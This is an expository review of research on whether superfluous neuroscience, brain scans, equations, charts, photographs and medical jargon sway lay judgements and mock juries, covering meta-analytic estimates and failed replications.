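Ali and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same trick without a brain scanner, for example with a machine that supposedly read handwriting or heartbeats. They accept that they cannot separate the influence of neuroimaging from that of experts in a university laboratory, and that the students may have been right to defer to specialists, especially when the system seemed to work. The study is therefore better evidence that a successful demonstration persuades people than that neuroscience does.

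### What persuades a mock jury

Researchers usually study decisions by asking people to imagine they are jurors, read a summary of a criminal case, and choose a verdict or sentence. Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, review these experiments and separate the effect of an expert's testimony about the brain from the effect of a picture. Isolating the picture's effect requires comparing the same testimony with and without it.

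Some early work did not make this comparison. Gurley and Marcus (2008) asked 394 people whether a murder defendant with a mental disorder was guilty or not guilty by reason of insanity. Insanity verdicts were more common when experts also described damage to the prefrontal cortex and showed MRI scans. But participants heard about the damage and saw the scans together, and brain damage is relevant to whether someone can control their impulses. Schweitzer and Saks (2011) separated the scans from the testimony in an insanity case with 1,170 people and found that the scans made no difference beyond the testimony.

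Schweitzer, Saks, Roskies and colleagues also tested a *mens rea* defence, in which the defendant claims to have lacked the intent the crime requires. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports four experiments with a nationally representative sample of 1,476 people eligible for jury service. Adding brain images to an expert's neuroscientific testimony did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgements of culpability.

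The evidence on whether the testimony itself affects verdicts is less clear. According to Aono and colleagues, a meta-analysis of the four experiments found that testimony with an image reduced guilty verdicts by 12%, compared with the defence attorney's unsupported claim of a neurological defect. Testimony without an image had no significant effect. A direct comparison between the two kinds of testimony found no significant difference, so these results don't establish that the image mattered. Testimony most likely has a small effect that these experiments could only sometimes detect.

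Greene and Cahill (2012) studied how 208 participants would sentence a defendant convicted of murdering a cellmate. All of them learned that he had psychosis. Some also learned about test results suggesting damage to the front of his brain, and others received those results along with MRI and PET images of the damage. A prosecution expert described his risk of future violence as either high or low.

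When the risk was high, jurors were 12 times less likely to choose death over life imprisonment if they heard about the test results, and 22 times less likely if they also saw the images. The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant, and with only about 35 people in each version, a few votes could have changed either one considerably. When the risk was low, the extra evidence made no difference, because jurors were already lenient. Discover's *Do Brain Scans Sway Juries?* cautions that the jurors were all psychology undergraduates, who may respond unusually to both brain scans and psychological tests.

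The best evidence that brain images affect decisions in court comes from *The impact of neuroimages in the sentencing phase of capital trials* (Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2014). It reports two experiments, with 825 and 882 people eligible to serve on a death-penalty jury. The experiments varied the defendant's diagnosis (psychopathy, schizophrenia or no disorder) and the expert evidence (clinical, genetic, neurological without images, or neurological with images). Images reduced death sentences and judgements of responsibility when the defendant had psychopathy, but increased judgements of responsibility when the defendant had schizophrenia. Neurological evidence without images reduced death sentences for the defendant with schizophrenia.

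Aono and colleagues nevertheless list no effect of images on death sentences in this research. The two accounts may be compatible, because the review covers only the experiment with 825 people, and the reduction for psychopathy may be relative to other evidence, such as a clinical diagnosis. With so many combinations of diagnosis and evidence, some differences could also be due to chance. A picture that helps one defendant and harms another does not fit the idea that brain images make any argument more persuasive.

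Three later studies found no effect of testimony or pictures on jurors' decisions. Mowle and colleagues (2016) used a robbery and assault case. LaDuke and colleagues (2018) showed jurors a video of the expert, which is closer to a real trial than a written summary. *The role of neurological and psychological explanations in legal judgments* (Marshall and colleagues, 2017) concerned a murderer with psychopathy.

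| Experiments | Mock jurors | Decision | Effect of testimony about the brain | Effect of adding a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and colleagues, *mens rea* defence | 1,476 | Verdict and sentence | No significant change without a picture | None |
| Schweitzer and Saks | 1,170 | Guilty or insane | More insanity verdicts, but compared with no testimony only when shown with a picture | None |
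| Greene and Cahill | 208 | Death or life in prison | Fewer death sentences if the risk of violence was high | None |
| Saks and colleagues | 825 and 882 | Death or life in prison | Fewer death sentences for schizophrenia | Depends on diagnosis; disputed |
| Mowle and colleagues | 419 | Verdict and sentence | None | None |
| Marshall and colleagues | 400 (testimony), 758 (picture) | Sentence | None, compared with a psychiatrist's testimony | None |
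| LaDuke and colleagues | 896 | Sentence | None | None |

Neuroscience thus affects verdicts less consistently than it affects felt understanding, a contrast that also appeared when researchers later pooled the experiments.

In lie detection, by contrast, the brain evidence concerns whether the defendant committed the crime. For *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making*, McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) gave 330 people a two-page summary of a murder trial. In one version, fMRI showed more activity in frontal brain areas when the defendant denied the killings than when he answered other questions truthfully. Other versions had incriminating evidence from a polygraph or thermal imaging of the face, or no lie-detection evidence.

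Jarrett (2011), in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, reports that 76% of those who read the fMRI version considered the defendant guilty, compared with 47% to 53% for the other three versions. The polygraph and thermal-imaging versions also pointed to a lie, so the presence of a lie-detecting machine alone can't explain the gap. Jurors may have believed that fMRI detects lies more accurately, which would be a mistake about the technology rather than a failure of reasoning. When an expert warned that the technique was unreliable, guilty verdicts fell to about the level of the other versions.

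Real jurors also discuss a case before they decide, but most of these experiments recorded only individual judgements. *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making* had participants deliberate and found that group verdicts differed from individual ones, so an effect measured in individuals may not be the same size in a jury.

### Less blame and more danger

Evidence of brain damage can give jurors reasons both to shorten a defendant's sentence and to lengthen it. If damage to the frontal lobes weakened his control over his impulses, he seems less to blame, which is a reason for a shorter sentence if a juror mainly wants to punish people as they deserve. But the damage is probably permanent, so he may do the same thing again, and a juror who mainly wants to protect the public may therefore favor a longer sentence. If both reasons carry similar weight, the average sentence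 may not change even though the evidence affected everyone. Stanford Law School's *Neuroscience and Sentencing* (2009) makes this argument about psychopathy, which jurors can see as both an illness and a sign of continuing danger.

If this account is right, brain evidence should help defendants most when the public will be safe whatever the jury decides. According to Stanford Law School, future danger matters less when the alternative to death is life without parole, because the defendant will never be released. Similarly, a defendant found insane is often confined in a hospital. Consistent with this, Aono and colleagues found that neuroscientific evidence reduced death sentences for at least some defendants in all three sets of death-penalty experiments, and increased insanity verdicts in both studies that tested them. It rarely changed the length of prison sentences.

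More direct evidence is mixed. In the *mens rea* experiments, jurors were more convinced that the defendant had limited control over his actions when the evidence was neuroscientific rather than clinical, but their verdicts did not shift to match. This may be because they saw the defendant as dangerous. Or they may have believed the expert about his self-control without accepting that he lacked intent, since a person can have poor self-control and still intend to hurt someone.

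Allen and colleagues (2019) varied blame and danger in the same experiment. They asked 330 people to sentence a man for sexual assault and told them either that he had a tumour in a brain region involved in impulse control or that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse-control disorder. Participants also read either that treatment had worked and his risk of reoffending was low, or that his condition was untreatable and the risk was high. According to Aono and colleagues, the tumour shortened sentences, and beliefs about responsibility, blame and self-control fully accounted for the reduction. A high risk lengthened sentences. Lower blame can therefore shorten a sentence while greater danger lengthens it, as the account requires. But the tumour reduced sentences by a similar amount at both risk levels. A tumour also differs from an impulse-control disorder in more than the mention of the brain.

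Marshall and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the account. Their participants thought a man with psychopathy was less dangerous, and more likely to benefit from treatment, when an expert gave a neurological explanation for his condition. Both judgements should have made them more lenient, yet the sentences they recommended did not change. In that case at least, a rise in perceived danger cannot explain why sentences stayed the same. Participants may have given more weight to the crime itself, or their opinion of the defendant may have changed too little to affect the sentence.

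## 2023 to 2025: the pooled estimate and new failures to replicate

By the early 2020s, the effects measured in experiments on irrelevant neuroscience ranged from slightly negative to very large. In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) combined 60 of these experiments, from 28 publications, in a meta-analysis with 13,088 observations. The journal version appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024.

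The pooled estimate covers experiments that compared material containing neuroscience text, brain images or both with similar material that had neither. It excludes participants with a degree in a relevant field. The outcomes ranged from satisfaction ratings to murder verdicts, so the estimate combines the seductive allure effect, the brain-image effect and the decisions of mock jurors.

Because the experiments differed so much, Bennett and McLaughlin used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments. They estimated an average effect of *g* = 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. With an effect this size, a randomly chosen reader shown the neuroscience gives a higher rating than one not shown it about 57% of the time.

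The prediction interval ran from −0.22 to 0.72. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven new experiments would have a true effect of zero or less. Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that 87% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

Eight results were outliers because their confidence intervals did not overlap with the interval around the average. Five were large effects, between 0.61 and 1.14, and three were slightly negative. Without these eight, the average fell to 0.20 and the prediction interval narrowed to between 0.00 and 0.40. Bennett and McLaughlin had no prior reason to discard them, and some of the largest effects came from Weisberg and colleagues' original materials. They still excluded the outliers when they compared groups of experiments, but reported that including them did not substantially change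 the patterns.

### Where the effect is larger

| Experiments | Average *g* | Chance that a random reader with neuroscience gives the higher rating | People needed per group to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 | 57% | 250 |
| Without the eight outliers | 0.20 | 56% | 390 |
| Within-subjects | 0.28 | 58% | – |
| Between-subjects | 0.18 | 55% | 485 |
| Between-subjects, satisfaction or felt understanding | 0.28 | 58% | 200 |
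| Between-subjects, agreement | 0.09 | 53% | 1,940 |

Effects were larger in experiments that let people compare versions than in between-subjects experiments, where each person saw only one (*p* = 0.012). Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this after their brain image made a difference only to people who had already read a summary without one. But the between-subjects average, which is the better guide to ordinary reading, was still above zero, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.24, so comparison cannot account for the whole effect.

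The effect varied most with the kind of outcome measured. Neuroscience made people more satisfied and made them feel they understood more, but it barely changed whether they agreed with a claim. Bennett and McLaughlin suggest that neuroscience changes how people feel about the material more than what they conclude from it.

But the experiments on agreement also differed from the others in what they tested. Of the 18, 11 were McCabe and Castel's lie-detector experiment and the ten repetitions of it by Michael and colleagues, all of which tested a picture and used the same article. Many of the experiments on satisfaction tested text. The low average for agreement might therefore mean that people's opinions are hard to change, or only that pictures have little effect. The low average does not depend on one article, because the other seven experiments on agreement found effects between −0.08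 and 0.12.

Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah avoided this problem by asking the same people several kinds of question about the same text. The neuroscience had a large effect on how well people thought they understood the text (*d* = 0.94) and a modest effect on how they rated the quality of the research. It had no effect on how convincing they found the research or how well they spotted its flaw. Ikeda and colleagues found that brain pictures could also make people feel they understood more. Both results suggest that the kind of question itself matters.

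Text had a larger effect than images, as Bennett and McLaughlin had predicted. They had also expected text and images together to have the largest effect, but the average for the combination was about the same as for images alone, and the results varied much more. At one extreme, Im and colleagues found that a sentence and a brain image together made articles about education more credible. At the other, Marshall and colleagues found that neuroscience did not change the sentences that mock jurors recommended. Again, the experiments differed in what they measured as well as in what they showed people.

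The results of courtroom studies varied for reasons specific to legal decisions. In an experiment by Phalen and colleagues (2021), mock jurors awarded more compensation for pain when it had been assessed with fMRI. Perricone and colleagues (2022) told people different reasons for imprisonment and asked them to sentence an offender before and after learning about neuroscientific evidence. The evidence had no overall effect on sentence length, but people lengthened the sentence if they had read that prison was meant to protect the public or allow time for rehabilitation, and shortened it if they had read that prison was for retribution. This is good support for the idea that brain evidence makes an offender seem both less to blame and more dangerous.

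### How far to trust the average

Bennett and McLaughlin did not preregister their analysis. They state which comparisons they had planned, including those between designs and between text and images. They decided to divide the experiments by outcome, satisfaction or agreement, only after seeing that the results for the two differed. A significance test overstates the evidence when researchers choose the groups because they have already seen a difference, so the *p*-value of less than 0.001 for this division is weaker evidence than it looks.

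When an experiment had several versions, they chose the "strongest" ones to compare. For example, if some participants saw neuroscience text and others saw the same text with an image, they used the version with the image. In Im and colleagues' experiment, this was the only version that made articles seem more credible, so the rule probably raised the estimate a little. They made a more demanding choice for the control condition, however, where they preferred a psychological explanation to no explanation.

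They also averaged good and circular explanations together. If neuroscience mainly helps circular explanations, as Weisberg and colleagues reported, the pooled figure understates its effect on those and overstates its effect on good ones.

A more serious problem is publication bias. A complete record should include small studies with unusually low results as well as unusually high ones. Bennett and McLaughlin found several small studies with large effects but very few with no effect. The preprint's abstract mentions this evidence, but the journal article's does not. They also traced four unpublished studies, one of them their own, and only one had found a significant effect. They accept that the true average effect may be lower than 0.25.

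They offer two replies. One is that seven of the eleven smallest studies measured satisfaction or quality, which tend to show larger effects anyway, so missing studies may not explain the pattern. This is reasonable, although they thought of it after seeing the data.

The other reply is a "fail-safe" calculation, which estimates that it would take 5,270 unpublished null results to make the average effect non-significant. With so many participants, even a tiny average effect would be statistically significant, so the calculation doesn't show how much unpublished results could shrink the effect. If researchers had left 60 experiments of similar size unpublished, with an average effect of zero, including them would halve the pooled effect to about 0.13, but it would still be significant. The calculation also assumes that the missing results average zero, when some of them may be negative.

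The meta-analysis makes it very likely that irrelevant neuroscience sometimes has an effect. The size of that effect is much less certain, and the between-subjects estimate of 0.18 may be somewhat too high for a single article read by a layperson.

### Who gives credit for irrelevant neuroscience

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, published in December 2024, tested the 2008 materials again with people outside psychology's usual samples. In total, 430 people aged 16 to 83 took part in its preregistered online study, in German or English. Each person rated explanations of up to four of the 18 original findings, each in a different version (good or circular, with or without superfluous neuroscience). The researchers put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, as Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had done.

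They divided the participants into six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to an academic post in neuroscience. The table below gives the effect of adding neuroscience at each level, calculated from the estimates in their statistical model. A figure of 2 means adding neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating, and a figure below 1 means it made a higher rating less likely.

| Highest level of expertise | People | Effect of neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
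|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| University degree in another subject | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field | 51 | × 0.6 |

Giving people a good explanation instead of a circular one also doubled the odds of a higher rating, so among people with only a high-school diploma, adding a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings about as much as giving an actual reason. The figures for individual levels of expertise are rough because they rest on the assumption that each step up changes the effect by the same amount. But the effect clearly declined overall with expertise (*p* < 0.001), which agrees with the original result that experts do not give explanations higher ratings for superfluous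 neuroscience.

The study did not find that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones. Like the results of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, this counts against the idea that neuroscience masks the faults of bad explanations. However, detecting a difference between two effects takes many more participants than detecting either effect alone. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants and stopped early because they ran out of time, so they could have missed a modest difference.

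Participants were also surprisingly lenient towards circular explanations, which explained nothing. On the scale from −3 to +3, circular explanations averaged 0.20 and good ones 0.89. Even some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

Students at Göttingen gave 887 classroom ratings of the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular explanation averaged −0.04 without neuroscience and 0.07 with it. The students, in their second or third year, did the exercise during a lecture on good scientific practice, which may have made them more critical. But people with roughly similar education in the online study also rated this item's good explanation higher without neuroscience, so something about the item itself probably makes its neuroscience unhelpful.

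A stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part. Results varied considerably from year to year, as expected when a class of 50 or 60 leaves about a dozen people for each version. A lecturer who ran the exercise once could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Failed tests of the reductive effect

In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* Wilson, Lonergan, Nagel and Meier could not reproduce the general preference for reductive explanations that Hopkins and colleagues had reported. They found no effect in three preregistered online experiments, which used materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to the original ones.

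The team had already presented the work at a 2023 conference, in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023). They also found that it made no difference whether the topic was politically contentious or whether participants were conservative or liberal. Political distrust of science is therefore an unlikely reason for the failure to replicate.

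The conference title refers to "credibility ratings", while the article's title refers to satisfaction. If participants were mainly judging whether explanations were credible, a null result would be less surprising, because neuroscience also has little effect on agreement.

Three failures to replicate are stronger evidence against a small effect when the experiments are large. Suppose the true effect is 0.18, the between-subjects average from the meta-analysis. An experiment with 130 people per group, about the size of Hopkins and colleagues' first study, would detect it only about 30% of the time, so three such experiments would all miss it about a third of the time. With 485 people per group, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Wilson and colleagues cautiously concluded that the effect "may not be as strong as previously thought".

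The failures to replicate also do not carry over directly to neuroscience, for which Hopkins and colleagues had found stronger evidence than for the other sciences. People might be impressed by the brain even if they have no general liking for reductive information. If the general reductive effect turns out to be absent, neuroscience would be more of a special case, and researchers would have to reconsider explanations of its allure that appeal to people's beliefs about the brain in particular.

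Another failure to replicate comes from a graduate course at Stanford University in which each student repeats a published experiment. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, analysed 176 of these attempts and judged 49% successful. One student repeated Hopkins and colleagues' 2016 experiment and found no significant effect of reductive information (*p* = 0.376), according to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications.

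In the same replication, participants also did not rate good explanations significantly higher than bad ones (*p* = 0.062). That difference was especially large in the original study, and almost every other experiment with similar materials has found it. An experiment that can't reliably detect a difference this large is unlikely to detect a subtler one, so this failure to replicate should carry little weight. The most likely reasons for the missing difference are a small sample or careless participants.

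The between-subjects design Hopkins and colleagues had used to test reductive information also made success less likely. Boyce and colleagues found that between-subjects experiments had an average success score of 36%, compared with 65% for within-subjects experiments. The students had ten weeks and small budgets, and a typical replication had fewer participants than the original study. In *Replication Project*, Howard, another student on the course, later set out to "rescue" the failed replication by trying again, but the project description does not give a result.

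### Preregistered evidence on the other side

The most extensive recent work, by Cruz and Lombrozo, did find an effect. Their nine experiments, all preregistered, had 6,698 participants in total. They tested scientific jargon in general rather than neuroscience in particular, but their circular explanations closely resemble those used by Weisberg and colleagues.

In their first experiment, satisfaction with circular explanations rose by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. A later experiment with 1,014 people found a slightly larger rise, of 0.80 points. In most of these comparisons, each person saw explanations both with and without jargon, which tends to produce larger effects.

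One experiment, with 1,012 people, left out that comparison. Participants read an invented social media post containing a circular explanation, with or without made-up technical terms, and the researchers removed a question about jargon that might have drawn attention to it. The terms reduced the gaps people perceived in the explanation by 0.44 points, and each one-point reduction was associated with a 0.65-point increase in satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives a 0.29-point rise in satisfaction, which accounted for the whole effect. The rise was larger, at about 0.42 points, in the preceding experiment, which used invented terms under less realistic conditions and without these precautions.

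Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people can partly correct themselves. In one experiment, participants rated circular explanations, tried to explain the phenomena in their own words, and then rated the same explanations again. Satisfaction with the explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. Trying to answer a follow-up question had a similar effect. This would make sense if people had assumed the jargon supplied a missing step, then found they could not say what it was.

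These results are hard to reconcile with the view that irrelevant scientific language no longer impresses people, but they do not contradict Wilson and colleagues. Cruz and Lombrozo wrote the terms into the explanation as if they were the missing steps between cause and effect. Information from a more basic science may fill that gap less well when it only appears alongside an explanation.

### Explaining the disagreement

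Wilson and colleagues raise the possibility that readers are becoming harder to impress with neuroscience text. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) had discussed the same idea as a possible reason the picture experiments failed.

The meta-analysis offers the most direct test of whether the effect has shrunk over time. The average effect fell by an estimated 0.011 a year, or about 0.17 over the 15 years after the 2008 studies. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.035 a year to a rise of 0.013, so over those 15 years the average effect could have fallen by about 0.5, enough to eliminate it, or risen by about 0.2. Even a definite decline wouldn't show that the public had changed, because replications tend to find smaller effects than original studies anyway.

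The Göttingen classroom comes closest to a controlled test of whether the effect has faded, since the same lecture included the same item almost every year from 2008 to 2022. The researchers saw no systematic change. But the item showed almost no benefit from neuroscience to begin with, so there was little effect to fade. A better test would give the materials that worked best in 2008 to large groups of similar readers every few years.

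Inattention among online participants could account for some failures. Suppose that 30% of participants answer without reading, about the share who failed the attention check in some of Michael and colleagues' experiments. A true effect of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.18, and detecting it would require twice as many people. Careless answers also shrink the difference between good and circular explanations, so a small difference can be a sign of inattention. The Stanford replication looks suspect by this standard. Michael and colleagues repeatedly found the effect of neuroscience text among Mechanical Turk participants who had passed the check, so online research in general does not look suspect.

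Differences between the findings that participants read about are a more plausible source of conflicting results. In the Göttingen online study, average ratings varied as much among the 18 findings as between good and circular explanations. That variation is in how much people liked the explanations overall, so it doesn't by itself show that neuroscience helps some explanations more than others. But the curse-of-knowledge results suggest that it does, as do the uneven results that Weisberg and colleagues found in 2015. An experiment with three or four findings could therefore succeed or fail depending on which ones the researchers picked. Several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments have the same limitation, because they used only three or five topics. The choice of findings can't fully explain Wilson and colleagues' failures to replicate, however, because some of their materials were identical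 to the originals.

The simplest explanation is that the effect is real but smaller than the early studies suggested. When Michael and colleagues repeated the 2008 comparison, they had already found less than half the original rise in ratings of circular explanations. A drop of that size is typical. Among the Stanford replications for which Boyce and colleagues could calculate an effect size, the median fell from 0.61 to 0.28. An effect of about 0.2 that varies with the topic and is strongest among people with little scientific training would produce a record much like this one, with a clearly positive average and many null results.

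## Charts, formulas and photographs: whether other scientific-looking additions persuade

Besides neuroscience, researchers have tested whether unnecessary equations, charts, photographs and medical terms make claims more persuasive. If these additions work as well as irrelevant neuroscience does, the effect may not be specific to neuroscience.

### An equation from the wrong paper

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether nonsensical mathematics impresses people. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that researchers there were too much in awe of equations.

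The experiment used 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk who said they had a master's degree or a PhD. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects the chances of getting a job. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and included an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

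Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more than the other one, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The result depended on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
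| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson counts medicine among the fields where the effect did not appear, but 16 people are too few to tell. The contrast between the scientists and the two large non-scientific groups is better supported. Experience of reading research did not help, as the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. As with the neuroscience experts in the 2008 study, knowledge of the subject that the addition comes from seems to protect people. Eriksson did not test this directly, and people who choose mathematics may differ from people who choose education in other ways.

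The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had built a model. Readers who couldn't follow the equation might reasonably have assumed that it represented extra work and given credit for that. Eriksson didn't test a version that mentioned a model without an equation, so we can't tell whether the equation itself made any difference.

### A bar chart for a cold remedy

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported that even a simple chart could make a claim more believable. Tal describes the experiments in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first experiment, 61 people on Mechanical Turk read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47% in the manufacturer's trials. Half of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers.

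People who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.12 for those who didn't. (The article prints a *t* of −0.21 for this difference, but this must be a misprint for about −2.1, since *p* is given as 0.04.) About 97% of those who saw the chart said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who didn't.

A second experiment, with 56 Cornell students, found a similar difference in ratings (5.75 compared with 4.66). One version of the chart had a vertical axis that started at 50%, which made the drop look larger, but it was no more persuasive than the other. Students remembered the figures equally well with and without a chart. The chart had more effect on those who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science". Tal and Wansink concluded that charts persuade because people associate them with science and may take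 them "as a cue to the scientific nature of claims" (quoted in The Journalist's Resource). In a third experiment, 57 visitors to a shopping mall read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who saw its chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, and the rest expected about four (*p* = 0.05).

These samples were very small. With 30 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.7 or more, so any significant result probably overestimated the effect. Dragicevic and Jansen later tested the claim again in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018) and were "unable to replicate the original study's findings". FORRT's *Blinded with science* lists theirs as the only replication on record. Their title raises another possibility, that a chart helps people see how large an improvement is. Tal and Wansink's memory test doesn't rule this out, because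 someone can remember two percentages without grasping how much they differ.

The failure is less surprising given that a bar graph had not raised ratings of reasoning in McCabe and Castel's first experiment either.

Wansink's other work has a poor record. Journals had retracted 13 of his articles by September 2018, according to TIME, and he retired in 2019 after Cornell found that he had committed academic misconduct, as Retraction Watch's *Another retraction to appear for Cornell food scientist Brian Wansink* notes. The paper on charts had not been retracted when Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* looked into it in March 2018. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets with the same results. The reanalysis offers some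 reassurance about the calculations but can't show whether the original result was a fluke. The failed replication is a better reason to doubt the paper than its second author's history.

### Photographs and the feeling of truth

Even photographs with nothing scientific about them can make claims seem truer. Newman, Garry and colleagues titled their 2012 paper *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*. They borrowed "truthiness" from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who used it for truth that comes from the gut. "Nonprobative" means the photograph is no evidence for or against the claim.

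In their first experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, half of them obscure. Some names came with a photograph of the person at work. The students had about three seconds to judge each claim. Half judged whether "This famous person is alive" was true, and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Photographs made both groups more likely to answer "true". If the students had simply taken a picture of a living person as evidence of life, the photographs should have made them less likely to accept that the person was dead.

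The effect reappeared with 48 Canadian students. In both experiments, it was clear only for the obscure names. A later experiment with 70 students used trivia, such as the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. A photograph of macadamia nuts made students more likely to believe it. Photographs had a clear effect only on claims that people found difficult, although the effect did not differ significantly between easy and difficult claims.

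Newman and colleagues explain this by how easily ideas come to mind. A reader who has never heard of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, has little to go on when judging whether he is alive. A photograph of him at a podium in front of a flag suggests that he is a politician and helps the reader imagine things about him. People tend to look for thoughts that support a claim they are considering, and the photograph makes such thoughts easier to produce. They may then mistake the thoughts, or how easily they came, for evidence.

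The effect doesn't depend on people's trust in cameras to record real events. Newman and colleagues tested another 54 students and gave some of them a short description instead of a photograph. The one for Key would have read "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". Descriptions worked about as well as photographs.

Newman and Garry were also among the researchers who repeated McCabe and Castel's lie-detector experiment ten times. The two sets of results seem to conflict, because a photograph of nuts made a claim more believable and a brain scan hardly did. The reason may be, as Michael and colleagues suggested, that most readers can't connect a scan to anything they know. But the tasks also differed, since Newman and colleagues' students made dozens of quick guesses, with and without photographs, while the readers of the lie-detector article saw one text and had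 more to base their judgement on.

### How well the photograph effect holds up

The photograph effect has replicated better than the chart effect, though much of the work comes from the same group. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) report several more successful replications in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (Fenn and colleagues, 2013) found that the effect lasted beyond the first few seconds, and *The truthiness of visual evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013) reports that it lasts up to two days.

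But the effect is small and limited. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, cite an average *d* of 0.23 from earlier experiments. They add that one team found the effect for positive claims but not negative ones, and that it appears only when the picture is related to the claim and people judge claims both with and without pictures. The last condition makes sense if people respond to how easy a claim is to think about, because a claim can feel unusually easy only in comparison with others. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, found that photographs did not make people more likely to answer "true" in an experiment on misleading information.

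Nadarevic and colleagues could not reproduce the effect. They ran two experiments with students in Norway (87 and 91 participants) and one with 64 people in Germany. Participants rated statements on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Some statements came with a picture, and some named a source. In the first experiment, naming an expert source raised the average rating from 4.06 to 4.36, and naming an unqualified one lowered it to 3.73. Adding a picture raised the average only from 4.04 to 4.06. Pictures also made little difference in the other two experiments (0.03 and 0.05 points).

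If each person's two averages correlate at 0.5, reliably detecting an effect of 0.23 takes about 150 people, so any one of these experiments could easily have missed it. It is harder to explain why all three found so little. Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that pictures matter only when people have no better information, and that source information and the repetition of statements overshadowed the pictures. They also took unusual care to choose pictures that gave no hint about whether a statement was true, whereas some pictures in earlier studies may have given such hints.

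Pictures can also bias people who understand them. Ögren, Nyström and Jarodzka (2017), in *There's more to the multimedia effect than meets the eye*, gave 36 engineering students eight vector calculus problems, each ending with a statement to accept or reject. Twenty of the students also saw a relevant, textbook-style graph with each problem. They were right only slightly more often than the others (56% of the time, compared with 52%), but they were significantly more likely to accept the statements, whether true or false (*p* = 0.026).

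One graph showed a curve on the surface of a sphere and raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 70%. Another correctly illustrated Gauss's formula, which relates what a volume produces to what flows out through its surface. But the statement shown with it got the formula subtly wrong, and only 10% of the students who saw the graph rejected the statement, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Eye tracking showed that students with graphs spent a smaller share of their time looking at the statements, and students who looked at the statements for longer tended to do better. These figures are rough because there were so few students and problems, but they suggest that a correct picture can make people more likely to accept a false claim that resembles the true one it illustrates.

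### Medical terms and COVID-19 vaccines

In *The seductive allure of technical language* (2021), Silas, Jones and colleagues tested whether technical words affect what people think of medical information and what they intend to do. On 16 December 2020, about two weeks after Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine, they asked 996 unvaccinated adults in the UK to read one explanation of how vaccines and herd immunity work.

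The good explanations described how a vaccine trains the immune system to recognise a virus. The circular ones said, in effect, that vaccines work because vaccination puts the vaccine in your body. The technical versions added or substituted terms such as "pathogens", "molecular compound" and "subcutaneously or intramuscularly". Participants first said whether the text had made them more or less likely to get vaccinated, and then rated the explanation. All three questions used seven-point scales, and 4 meant no change in intention. The researchers' estimates give these averages:

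| Explanation | How good | How satisfying | Likelihood of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 6.35 | 5.91 | 5.00 |
| Good, technical | 6.11 | 5.67 | 4.93 |
| Circular, plain | 5.36 | 5.02 | 4.76 |
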